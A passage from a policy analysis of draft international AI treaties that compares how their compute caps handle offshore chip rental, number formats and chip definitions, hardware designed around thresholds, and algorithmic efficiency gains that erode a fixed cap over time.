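The Miotti–Wasil draft is stronger once training is over. It bans the possession, transfer and use of models above its cap, so A, B and C would have to keep the finished model out of their countries even if the company had trained it entirely in D. The MIRI draft does not expressly ban using a model trained illegally abroad. The Miotti–Wasil draft also directs parties to report anyone they suspect of developing highly dangerous AI to the United Nations Security Council, wherever that person is.

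Aguirre relies more on chip makers. The United States would first make a request to companies that are based there, do business there or use chips made there. Manufacturers that do business in the country would then have to build in controls so that any cluster faster than 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, needs regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. These controls could work in D without D's consent, but they would not cover older chips that lack them or chips from makers outside the scheme. The reference to chips made in the United States is also too narrow, since TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan. The run in the example would be legal anyway, because it uses less than a six-hundredth of Aguirre's cap.

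### How companies have responded to export controls

American export controls offer some evidence of how companies respond to territorial limits. For years the controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China but generally let Chinese companies rent the same chips elsewhere. In June 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. The company rented them through a Malaysian firm with local directors and an offshore parent. If each server had eight H100s, the 300 servers could have performed 10^24 operations in about five days.

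*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, February 2026) calls cloud rental a "path of least resistance" around the controls. It cites reports that customers linked to China hid their identities behind intermediaries in countries with permissive rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that in August an American agency was mapping how Chinese developers legally rented Nvidia chips abroad.

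Nvidia then set its own limit, reportedly telling foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A provider could still earn nearly half its revenue from Chinese customers. Within days, Chinese developers were trying to rent more capacity abroad because they feared that a scandal at Nvidia would lead Washington to tighten the rules, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

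The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau said its new rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence for data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

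The licence requirement starts above 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). That equals about 758 H100s, which could reach MIRI's cap in roughly 15 days. Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because of the risk that buyers will pass the chips on. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. A photograph in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) shows a large data centre that Megaspeed was building in Malaysia in October.

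The ultimate-parent test would improve the MIRI draft. The Malaysian case shows how easily a company can rent chips through a local firm, so a treaty that assigns responsibility by registration alone would often hold the wrong state responsible. Article II could place a company within the jurisdiction of its parent's home state as well as the state where it is registered. But the American rule is too new to show how well the test works. Tang and Tran warned that tighter limits on cloud access could push customers towards smuggled chips or providers outside American control.

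The comparison with a treaty has limits. Export controls restrict who can use the chips, so a Chinese company could benefit from moving its work to any country with chips to rent. A compute cap restricts what anyone may train, so a company gains nothing by moving from A to C if both enforce it, and only non-parties are useful as hosts. China also had no duty to stop its companies from renting chips abroad, whereas A would have promised under the treaty to stop its company.

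If the cap is low, even one non-party host is a serious problem. With 1,000 H100s and no chips in C, D could reach MIRI's cap in about 12 days. Reaching Aguirre's cap with the same chips would take about 32 years.

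## Number formats, chip types and the definition of an operation

A government can also get around a training cap by exploiting the treaty's definition of an operation. Computers can store the same number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and the drafts differ on which calculations count. NVIDIA has already carried out a training run that used more than six times the cap of 10^24 operations, but one definition, read literally, would count almost none of that run's operations.

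### Why developers use shorter numbers

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, some bits give the size, and the rest give the digits. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits. NVIDIA's 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by NVIDIA, explains how a network can learn from such coarse numbers. The chip handles them in blocks of 16 and stores a more precise scale factor for each block. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, a scale factor of 0.005 lets the chip store it as 6. Another number in the block, 0.012, becomes 2.4, which the chip must round to 2 or 3. When the chip calculates how to adjust the parameters, it rounds at random, with a 40% chance of rounding 2.4 up and a 60% chance of rounding it down, so the errors average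 out.

Shorter numbers save memory as well as time. According to *MOSS* (2025), most software for training language models uses 16 bits by default, and 8-bit training arrived with the H100's generation of chips. NVIDIA's GB200 chips do 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and its GB300 chips do it six times as fast.

The move from 32 to 16 bits barely reduced quality, partly because developers kept a 32-bit master copy of the parameters. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in 8 bits, after smaller tests showed that this raised the model's error in predicting text by less than 0.25%. Going down to 4 bits reduced quality more. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in both 8 and 4 bits, and the 4-bit version ended with about 1.5% more error. The two scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, but the 4-bit version scored 56.7% on programming,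 against 59.5% for the 8-bit version.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the method. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), six 4-bit versions of an 8-billion-parameter model ended with 0.9% to 2.9% more error than a 16-bit version. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues reduced the gap to about 1.2% for one model and 0.8% for another by keeping the last 15% of each network in 16 bits. When they trained every layer of the smaller model in 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens.

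It is less clear whether the loss grows or shrinks in larger runs. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue that part of it persists however long training lasts, because rounded parameters can keep jumping between two values. Under their formula, developers with more compute should use numbers with more bits. But they fitted the formula to models with at most 0.9 billion parameters, and the result of the largest 4-bit run is more favourable to 4-bit training.

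*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 4-bit run in which NVIDIA trained a model with 55 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, using about 6.6 × 10^24 operations. At three points, NVIDIA switched a copy of the model to 16 bits and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's error was on average less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. The copies had already done most of their training in 4 bits, so the comparison may miss some lasting damage from the lower precision. Even so, 4-bit training clearly works at several times the compute cap in the two treaty texts.

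### Three ways to count the same run

The Miotti–Wasil draft defines FLOP as "single-precision (32-bit) floating point operations". The MIRI draft counts the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total number in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. The rules that trace a model's history back to September 2021 assign weights of 0.7 for a 4-bit multiplication, 1.0 for 8-bit, 1.2 for 16-bit and 1.3 for 32-bit.

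The table applies each definition to a run of 2 × 10^24 operations, twice the cap in the treaty texts.

| Format of the run | Miotti–Wasil draft, read literally | MIRI draft | Weighted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 0 | 2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 0 | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 16-bit | 0 | 2 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 32-bit | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24, if a 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones | 2.6 × 10^24 |

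Miotti and Wasil can hardly have intended these counts of zero, since 16-bit training was already standard in 2023. But read literally, their draft would allow both DeepSeek-V3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. The draft's yearly conference could lower the thresholds, but that would not solve the problem, because a count of zero is below any threshold.

A state that objected could point out that chips multiply short numbers but add up the results in 32 bits. If every addition counts, half of the operations in the 8-bit run are 32-bit. That makes 10^24, which reaches the cap but does not exceed it. The true share is probably smaller because, according to NVIDIA, the chip computes a partial sum for each block and then adds these sums together in higher precision. For the 4-bit run, that could mean as few as one 32-bit addition for every 32 operations, or about 6 × 10^22 in total. Deleting the reference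 to 32 bits would be much better than arguing about this.

Under the MIRI draft, a developer can't lower the count by using shorter numbers. The draft's weak point is that it doesn't define "equivalent". A 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit operations by bit length, about 15 by speed on an H100, and about one by its effect on the model. Converting by speed would raise the count for the 32-bit run in the table to 3 × 10^25. Nobody would use 32 bits to evade a cap, so the ambiguity is mainly a problem for researchers with old software who might cross the monitored threshold by accident. An annex could count each 32-bit operation as two 16-bit ones.

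The weights are meant to reflect how much each format contributes to a model's quality, and they are open to negotiation. The recent experiments suggest that 0.7 is too low for 4-bit operations. In the formula that Pistillo and Villalobos use, 1% more error corresponds to about 6% less compute. Text is never fully predictable, so some error always remains, and the formula leaves this out. Including it raises the 6% to perhaps 20%. A 4-bit operation would therefore be worth 80% to 94% of a 16-bit one, but it counts as only 58% under the weighted rules. A developer under a weighted cap could get roughly 40% to 60% more useful training just by switching from 16 to 4 bits.

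Weighting operations by number format also requires inspectors to know which format the chips used. For runs above MIRI's monitored threshold, they can read it in the training code. For other runs, they would need a meter on the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that H100s already have counters for floating-point operations, but these exist for debugging and can be manipulated through the chip's control software. Secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. MIRI's rule requires less information, because for formats of up to 16 bits the inspector only has to know the total number of operations.

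### Integers, skipped operations and analogue chips

Developers can also train models with integers, which are not floating-point numbers. Agrusa and colleagues cite methods that use 8-bit and 4-bit integers. The MIRI draft defines "floating-point operations" by "the number of mathematical operations done", which seems to include integer operations despite the term. US Executive Order 14110 avoided this ambiguity by counting "integer or floating-point operations", and a treaty could copy those words.

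Some neural networks do very little multiplication. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a design that avoids matrix multiplication, the main operation in ordinary networks. Researchers tested it at up to about 3 billion parameters. Most of its parameters can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the chip adds, subtracts or ignores each input. A treaty should therefore count additions as operations even when they are not paired with multiplications.

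The treaty should also state that only the operations a chip performs count, not those it skips. When two of every four parameters are zero, an H100 can skip the multiplications by zero, which doubles its rated speed. A run of 1.8 × 10^24 operations would then count as 9 × 10^23. Counting skipped operations, however, would penalize mixture-of-experts models. Including the idle experts would raise DeepSeek-V3's total from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 6 × 10^25.

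Analogue chips don't perform separate operations. In one common design, the chip stores each parameter as the electrical conductance of a tiny component, applies the inputs as voltages and measures the currents. A grid of 256 by 256 components replaces 65,536 multiplications and about as many additions in a single step. A treaty annex could count the digital operations that the grid replaces, about 131,000 per step. So far, analogue chips have mostly run small models that were already trained, so this gap in the definition is not urgent.

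### Measuring a chip

The MIRI draft also measures the chips themselves, so that inspectors can tell which clusters to monitor. It uses Total Processing Performance (TPP), a metric from American export controls. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 in 16 bits has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824, which the draft calls one H100-equivalent. The result is practically the same in 8 bits, where the chip is twice as fast.

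The unit gives the same result in every format as long as halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. That isn't true of the B300, the processor in GB300 systems, which does about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second but 15,000 trillion 4-bit ones. Its TPP is 40,000 in 16 bits and 60,000 in 4 bits, or 2.5 and 3.8 H100-equivalents. An owner could therefore keep six B300s unmonitored if the 16-bit figure applies, but only four if the 4-bit figure does. The MIRI draft doesn't specify which to use, whereas the American rules use the format with the highest TPP.

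MIRI's memory limit keeps this gap from mattering in practice for now. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a fifth chip would take the cluster over the 1,280-gigabyte limit, whatever the cluster's TPP. The memory limit would also catch a large cluster of chips built only to add, which would have a TPP of zero because TPP counts only steps that both multiply and add.

A more basic problem is that the draft measures training runs and chips differently. A 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one toward a run's total, but only a quarter as much toward a chip's TPP. The two-year estimate that Scher and colleagues give for the largest unmonitored cluster assumes 8-bit training. If four B300s did every operation in 4 bits, at half their 4-bit speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in just over a year, but Agrusa and colleagues found training entirely in 4 bits unstable. If 15% of the operations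 stay in 16 bits, the chips need about 22 months, so the two-year estimate still roughly holds. Better methods for training entirely in 4 bits would shorten that time on the same chips.

### Which chips count

The draft defines AI chips as specialised circuits "designed primarily for AI computations" and adds that the term "may" include other hardware that owners can effectively repurpose. The drafters' commentary says that no clear line separates AI chips from others, so a cluster's total capacity should decide whether inspectors monitor it. But the definition of a covered cluster refers to "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", without saying whether the networked chips must be AI chips too. The list of examples includes "every supercomputer", which supports the reading that they need not be. Replacing "AI chips" with "chips that can train or run AI" would remove the ambiguity.

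Repurposed consumer hardware can be powerful. In 2010 the US Air Force linked 1,760 PlayStation 3 consoles into a computer that performed about 500 trillion operations per second. At 32 bits, that is a TPP of 16,000, or one H100-equivalent. Consumer hardware is now far more efficient, and a single NVIDIA RTX 5090, a graphics card for games, has a TPP of about 6,700. A set of 37 stays just within the limit of 16 H100-equivalents and would cost about $74,000 at the launch price of $2,000 each, compared with $500,000 for 16 H100s. The high price of H100s is therefore not a reliable barrier to owning that much capacity, although the slow links between such cards make them much worse for training a large model.

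The draft also treats AI chips as a subset of "advanced computer chips", which it defines as chips made on a 28-nanometre process, introduced around 2011, or a newer one. Google's first AI chip, from 2015, was a 28-nanometre design with a TPP of 736, so 344 of them would have the same total TPP as 16 H100s, though their memory was too slow for serious training. A similar chip made on a 40-nanometre process would fall outside the definition, however many a state made. Mythic, an American company, has made analogue AI chips on such a process. The 28-nanometre limit is useful for export controls on ordinary chips, but the definition of AI chips doesn't need it.

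Article VII lets the Coalition Technical Body restrict the precision of a chip's arithmetic to distinguish AI from other work. Such a restriction could help at a weather centre, since many simulations need 64-bit numbers and AI runs slowly in that format. But it would not separate training a model from running one, because both now work in low-precision formats. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's 4-bit and 16-bit versions of a model both solved 52.2% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, although the 4-bit version did slightly worse on several other tests.

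Scher and colleagues leave the precise definition of AI chips to an annex that nobody has written. Other unwritten annexes would list chipmaking equipment and the factories that inspectors must monitor. Leaving such details to technical experts is normal in arms control, but nobody can meet the 120-day deadline for declaring clusters without knowing which chips count. The United States and China can each veto a later change, and both have chip companies that would benefit from a narrow definition. The annex on AI chips should therefore be ready before anyone signs.

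### AI without a neural network

The MIRI draft's definition of AI covers almost any system that plans, learns or acts. Its definition of a training run is narrower because it describes parameters as specifications of how information moves "through a neural network". A program could improve by rewriting its own source code, testing thousands of versions and keeping the best. This could use enormous amounts of computation without adjusting any neural network parameters, so the cap would not apply.

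The drafters' commentary warns that a treaty limited to machine learning could push researchers towards other methods, such as brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms and older approaches based on explicit rules. The drafters rely on the research restrictions to deal with these methods, and expect to update the agreement if one succeeds. The Miotti–Wasil draft covers more than machine learning, since it caps the compute "required to develop" any AI system. But a program that reasons with explicit rules mostly compares symbols and looks things up in memory, and does little floating-point arithmetic in any format.

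Negotiators could define training as any process that improves an AI by changing its parameters, code or stored data. Taken literally, this definition would include a programmer fixing a bug or a company updating a database. An exemption for small amounts of computation would exclude most of these cases, but someone would still have to decide how to count symbol comparisons, which TPP doesn't help with.

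### Chips designed to fit a limit

Chip makers can design around a numerical definition, as NVIDIA did with American export controls. Ansari explains that under these controls, performance thresholds determine which AI chips need a licence. The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. These chips kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

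A year later the United States dropped the limit on the speed of links between chips and set the main limit at a TPP of 4,800, with lower limits for chips with high performance per unit of area. NVIDIA then designed the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,400 but more memory than an H100, so it was slow at training but good at running models. In April 2025 the United States began to require an export licence for the H20 as well. NVIDIA also sold the RTX 4090 D and RTX 5090 D, versions of its gaming cards with TPPs of about 4,700 and 4,750.

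None of this violated the rules, and the companies had no duty to respect the rules' purpose. The 2022 rule was easy to design around because it restricted only chips that exceeded both limits, so NVIDIA could lower whichever figure mattered less to its customers. The MIRI draft is better in this respect because it covers any cluster that exceeds either the speed limit or the memory limit. If only the speed limit applied, an owner could keep 106 H20s unmonitored, with eight times the memory of 16 H100s. The memory limit reduces the maximum to 13 H20s.

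A chip maker could still design for both limits at once, for example with fast 4-bit arithmetic, little memory and very fast links between chips. Under a treaty, the company would need permission for much of the research, but not for a design that already existed when the treaty took effect.

### Definitions that wear out

A treaty can define an operation in a way that also covers future chips. A clause that counts every arithmetic operation as at least one, in any format and on any hardware, would not need revision when 2-bit training arrives. Weights assigned to particular number formats would need revision, because they depend on methods that improve every few months. A fixed list of AI chips would also need revision, as would any limit based on a few chip features, because designers could improve the others.

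Falling hardware prices also weaken a fixed limit on cluster size. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 37% a year, the current rate in Rahman's study, the price of 16 H100-equivalents will fall from $500,000 to about $100,000 in five years. Far more people could then buy an unmonitored cluster, or accidentally own one that exceeds the limit. At the 6% a year that Rahman assumes under the treaty, the price would still be about $370,000.

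The European Union's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's compute thresholds when necessary to reflect "increased hardware efficiency", as Harned points out. The MIRI draft lets the Technical Body propose changes to technical definitions but schedules no review of them other than a general conference every three years. NVIDIA has released new AI chips about once a year.

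## Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Models trained under a treaty's cap would keep improving even if the treaty counted every operation worldwide correctly, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the cap in the two treaty texts. Its gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much compute and does much better on the MMLU benchmark, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by the research group Epoch AI. A developer who benefits from such progress hasn't exploited a gap in the treaty's wording.

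### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It improves through new network designs and training methods, and also through better training data. Effective compute expresses the improvement as a single number:

effective compute = C × g^t

C is the compute of the training run, g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year, and t is the number of years since a chosen base year. If g is 3, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years after the base year has an effective compute of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. It should produce a model about as good as a run nine times larger would have produced in the base year. Rearranging the formula gives the time until a run of size C₁ matches a base-year run of size C₂:

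t = ln(C₂ / C₁) / ln g

Algorithms also become more efficient while states negotiate. Scher and colleagues accept that by the time an agreement takes effect, models trained at their cap will be more capable than models of that size today, "potentially much more". If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), then after a two-year delay a run at the cap would be equivalent to nearly three times DeepSeek-V3's training compute.

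### Estimates of the yearly gain

The drafters' figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a standard formula for a model's error in predicting text:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that no model can remove. A, B, α and β are constants. The researchers assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more effective by a constant percentage every year, and fitted those percentages to the models' errors. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error fell by a factor of about three each year.

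This is a rough estimate of past progress. According to Epoch AI, its 95% confidence interval with updated data runs from 1.5 to 64. The method also falsely assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date, and correcting this could make the estimate much lower.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the sources of the gain. They trained small Transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, and small LSTMs, the kind that Transformers replaced after 2017. They also removed later refinements from the Transformer to see how much compute each one saved. Together, all the changes they tested on small models, including the switch from LSTMs, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

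The LSTM's disadvantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical training compute for notable models in 2023, gives a total efficiency gain since 2012 of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla paper's better balance between model size and training data contributes another factor of 3.7.

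Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the scale being extrapolated to. If the result holds, a cap would end the part of the measured yearly gain that came from developers using the same few inventions in ever larger runs. Developers at 10^24 FLOP already have the full benefit of the Transformer. Excluding the Transformer, the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct is only about 9.5-fold, or roughly 1.5-fold a year if all of it came between 2017 and 2023.

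Recent estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for the least training compute. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgement. The author expects a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's best guess is 10-fold, with an interval from 2 to 50.

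The method of drawing lines is fragile because few models fit any one line. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute, which taken literally means a 240-million-fold improvement a year. But the high estimates also cover things that the older ones left out:

- They include some post-training. Early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about ten times more training compute on some science and mathematics tests.
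- They can include distilled models whose teachers' compute nobody counted. This part of the gain is the distillation loophole under another name, and it can't take developers beyond what the best available teacher can do.
- They rely on test scores, which developers can raise by training for the tests.

Better data may explain much of the rest. Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept improving during a recent year in which training compute barely grew, which is hard to explain by scale. Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b suggests a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. This comparison is especially relevant to a treaty because both models used the same amount of compute.

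### The falling price of using AI

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This much-quoted figure, from September 2026, is easy to mistake for an estimate of g, but it isn't one. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example of an even faster fall. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did the same for 0.04 cents a question.

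The price of running a finished model falls when chips get cheaper or when competition cuts profit margins, but neither changes how many operations a developer needs to train one. A developer can also lower that price by using more training compute, because a small model trained on an unusually large amount of text can replace a bigger one that costs more to run.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these causes. It finds that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It then looks only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divides by the fall in hardware prices, which leaves about 3-fold a year for algorithms, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The match with Ho and colleagues' figure is weaker support than it looks, because *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running models, while Ho and colleagues measure the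 compute for training them.

### What a cap permits after a few years

The table applies the formula to five values of g. The last column shows when one H100 could do the work that took 16 in the base year, at which point the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall to a single chip.

| Yearly gain | Source of the figure | A 10^24 run matches a base-year run of 10^26 after | A 10^24 run matches a base-year run of 10^27 after | One H100 replaces 16 after |
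|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, without the Transformer | 11.4 years | 17.0 years | 6.8 years |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 6.2 years | 9.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 years | 3.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI's highest estimate | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 8 months |

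If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer under the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP could match a base-year run of 10^27 FLOP, the limit Aguirre proposes, after 6.3 years. The draft's monitored threshold is a hundredth of its cap, so after 4.2 years a developer could match a base-year run of 10^24 FLOP without reporting it. Cutting the cluster limit from 16 H100s to 8, as Scher and colleagues suggest may be necessary, would offset less than eight months of progress.

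The highest estimate, 60-fold a year, is a poor basis for long projections. If that rate held for five years, a single H100 could do the equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP training run in about a second. Such a rate probably describes a burst of progress, when developers had just discovered reasoning models and had strong teacher models to learn from.

Even a moderate rate of algorithmic progress may not last under a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as developers have enough training compute to use them. Under a fixed cap, effective compute would then level off however much the algorithms improved. The actual outcome is probably somewhere between this plateau and steady growth. Nobody has observed such a plateau, so drafters would be unwise to count on one.

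### Finding better algorithms with little compute

A cap might also slow the discovery of better algorithms, because researchers have to train models to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It used the original paper for each innovation to estimate the total compute of the experiments and the speed of the hardware. The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on one machine with eight chips.

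Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training. Many of these reorganised a calculation without changing its result, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. They could still require a lot of hardware. Work on ZeRO, a method for dividing training among many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have fitted under various caps. Limiting total operations to GPT-2's training compute, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting researchers to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

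The MIRI draft bans much of the research into better algorithms directly, but its compute thresholds alone would restrict that research even less than Barnett's caps. Barnett's hypothetical cap on operations covers the total used in all the experiments behind an innovation, whereas the draft's thresholds allow any number of separate runs below 10^22 FLOP without a report.

The catalogue leaves out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so developers used more compute than it shows, though researchers under a cap would waste less. The compute used to develop new innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed almost none. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might begin to slow discovery.

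Gundlach and colleagues are more hopeful about caps. If an algorithm's advantage appears only in large runs, researchers limited to small ones may never notice it, so regulation that limits compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments and that many of the most notable inventions, including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most compute. Small experiments can also overstate an algorithm's advantage. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

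These arguments apply more strongly to a cap of 10^20 FLOP than to one of 10^24. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it was already large enough for its inventors to notice in small experiments. The Chinchilla result is a better example of a gain that is hard to see in small runs, where the old and new ways of balancing model size and data perform almost equally well. But the final Chinchilla model took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which both treaty texts would have allowed. On its own, a cap of 10^24 mostly prevents developers from using their discoveries in larger runs, and leaves them plenty of room to make new ones.

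### Hooker's critique of fixed thresholds

In the 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues against fixed thresholds because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. A fixed threshold written into law therefore goes out of date, and it misses models that owe their abilities to better data or to extra computation when they run. Hooker recommends thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, combined with other indicators of risk.

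Hooker was writing mainly about laws that use compute to select models for scrutiny. Such a threshold has to rise as developers train larger models, or it will eventually select all of them. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European Union's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for a similar reason. The threshold for a ban has to fall instead, because less and less compute is needed to train a dangerous model. If treaty drafters copied Hooker's moving threshold without reversing its direction, they would loosen the cap.

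Scher and colleagues accept much of the critique. They set their cap below the level they consider dangerous to leave a buffer against better algorithms, restrict research for the same reason, and allow the numbers to change. Compute also remains easier to detect, measure and restrict than data or algorithms, as Ansari notes.

That is a good argument for measuring compute, but it doesn't justify any particular cap. By the estimates in the table, a hundredfold safety margin would last between 13 months and 11 years, so a cap's effectiveness depends heavily on the procedure for lowering it.

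### Whether revisions can keep pace

Under the Miotti–Wasil draft, the parties review the thresholds every year. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the cap will be at most three times too high by each review. That error is tolerable because the drafters chose the cap only to the nearest power of ten. If efficiency improves 60-fold a year, developers could train the equivalent of a 6 × 10^25 FLOP run before the first review.

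The Aguirre proposal lets an agency lower the limit. This is quicker than waiting for a conference, but the agency could also choose not to act. Companies that had built data centres for training runs just below 10^27 FLOP would press it not to lower the limit.

Under the MIRI draft, the emergency procedure for the cluster limit also covers the training thresholds, so the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body can lower the cap immediately. The change lapses after thirty days if the United States or China refuses approval in the Executive Council. The procedure is fast enough for any plausible rate of algorithmic progress. In thirty days, efficiency improves by about 9% if it is growing 3-fold a year, and by about 40% if it is growing 60-fold a year.

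The veto is the weak point because the old cap stays in force when the Council disagrees, and that cap permits more capable models every month as algorithms improve. A government that wants a looser treaty can therefore get one by doing nothing. The draft doesn't say whether the Director-General could keep reissuing an emergency change, but either state could veto that as well.

The agency also has to know when algorithms have improved. It would learn something about this by monitoring runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and testing the finished models. But if some gains grow with scale, a new method could look modest at 10^22 FLOP and turn out far more powerful at the cap. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Transformer brought a gain of about 7-fold, or two years of ordinary progress, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate about 77-fold at 2017 compute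 levels, or four years of progress. Any review would come after such a jump, and Barnett's *The Closing Window* warns that governments may recognise a dangerous threshold only after they have passed it.

Lowering the cap late does not undo earlier legal training. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep running models trained lawfully under the earlier cap. The Miotti–Wasil draft bans possession, so a lower threshold would also outlaw existing models, including any copies already spread around the world.

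An automatic schedule would solve the veto problem. The cap could fall threefold every year unless the parties agreed to stop it, so it would keep tightening during a deadlock. The European Union's AI Act allows updates but, as Ansari points out, has no such formula. Another option is majority voting. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals lets a two-thirds majority tighten its limits for every party, with effect after six months. However, the United States and China would give up a great deal of control if they agreed to this for AI.

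An automatic schedule needs a value for g, and estimates vary too widely to settle on one. A schedule based on 10-fold a year would lower the cap to 10^19 FLOP after five years, which a single H100 can do in under three hours. If the true rate were 3-fold, the treaty would by then be banning models no better than one trained with 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP in the base year, an amount the MIRI draft originally let anyone use without asking.

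The limit on cluster size has to fall along with the cap. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a cap that held capability constant would fall to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach that in three days, compared with two years for the original cap. Lowering the cap takes only a decision, but lowering the cluster limit means finding the owners of ever smaller sets of chips and moving their hardware into monitored facilities. The MIRI draft allows 120 days for the first round of this, when the sets are largest. After about 3.3 years at the same rate of progress, one high-end gaming card could do the work that took 16 H100s at the start, and inspectors would have to start looking in people's homes.

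## Bans on research into more efficient AI

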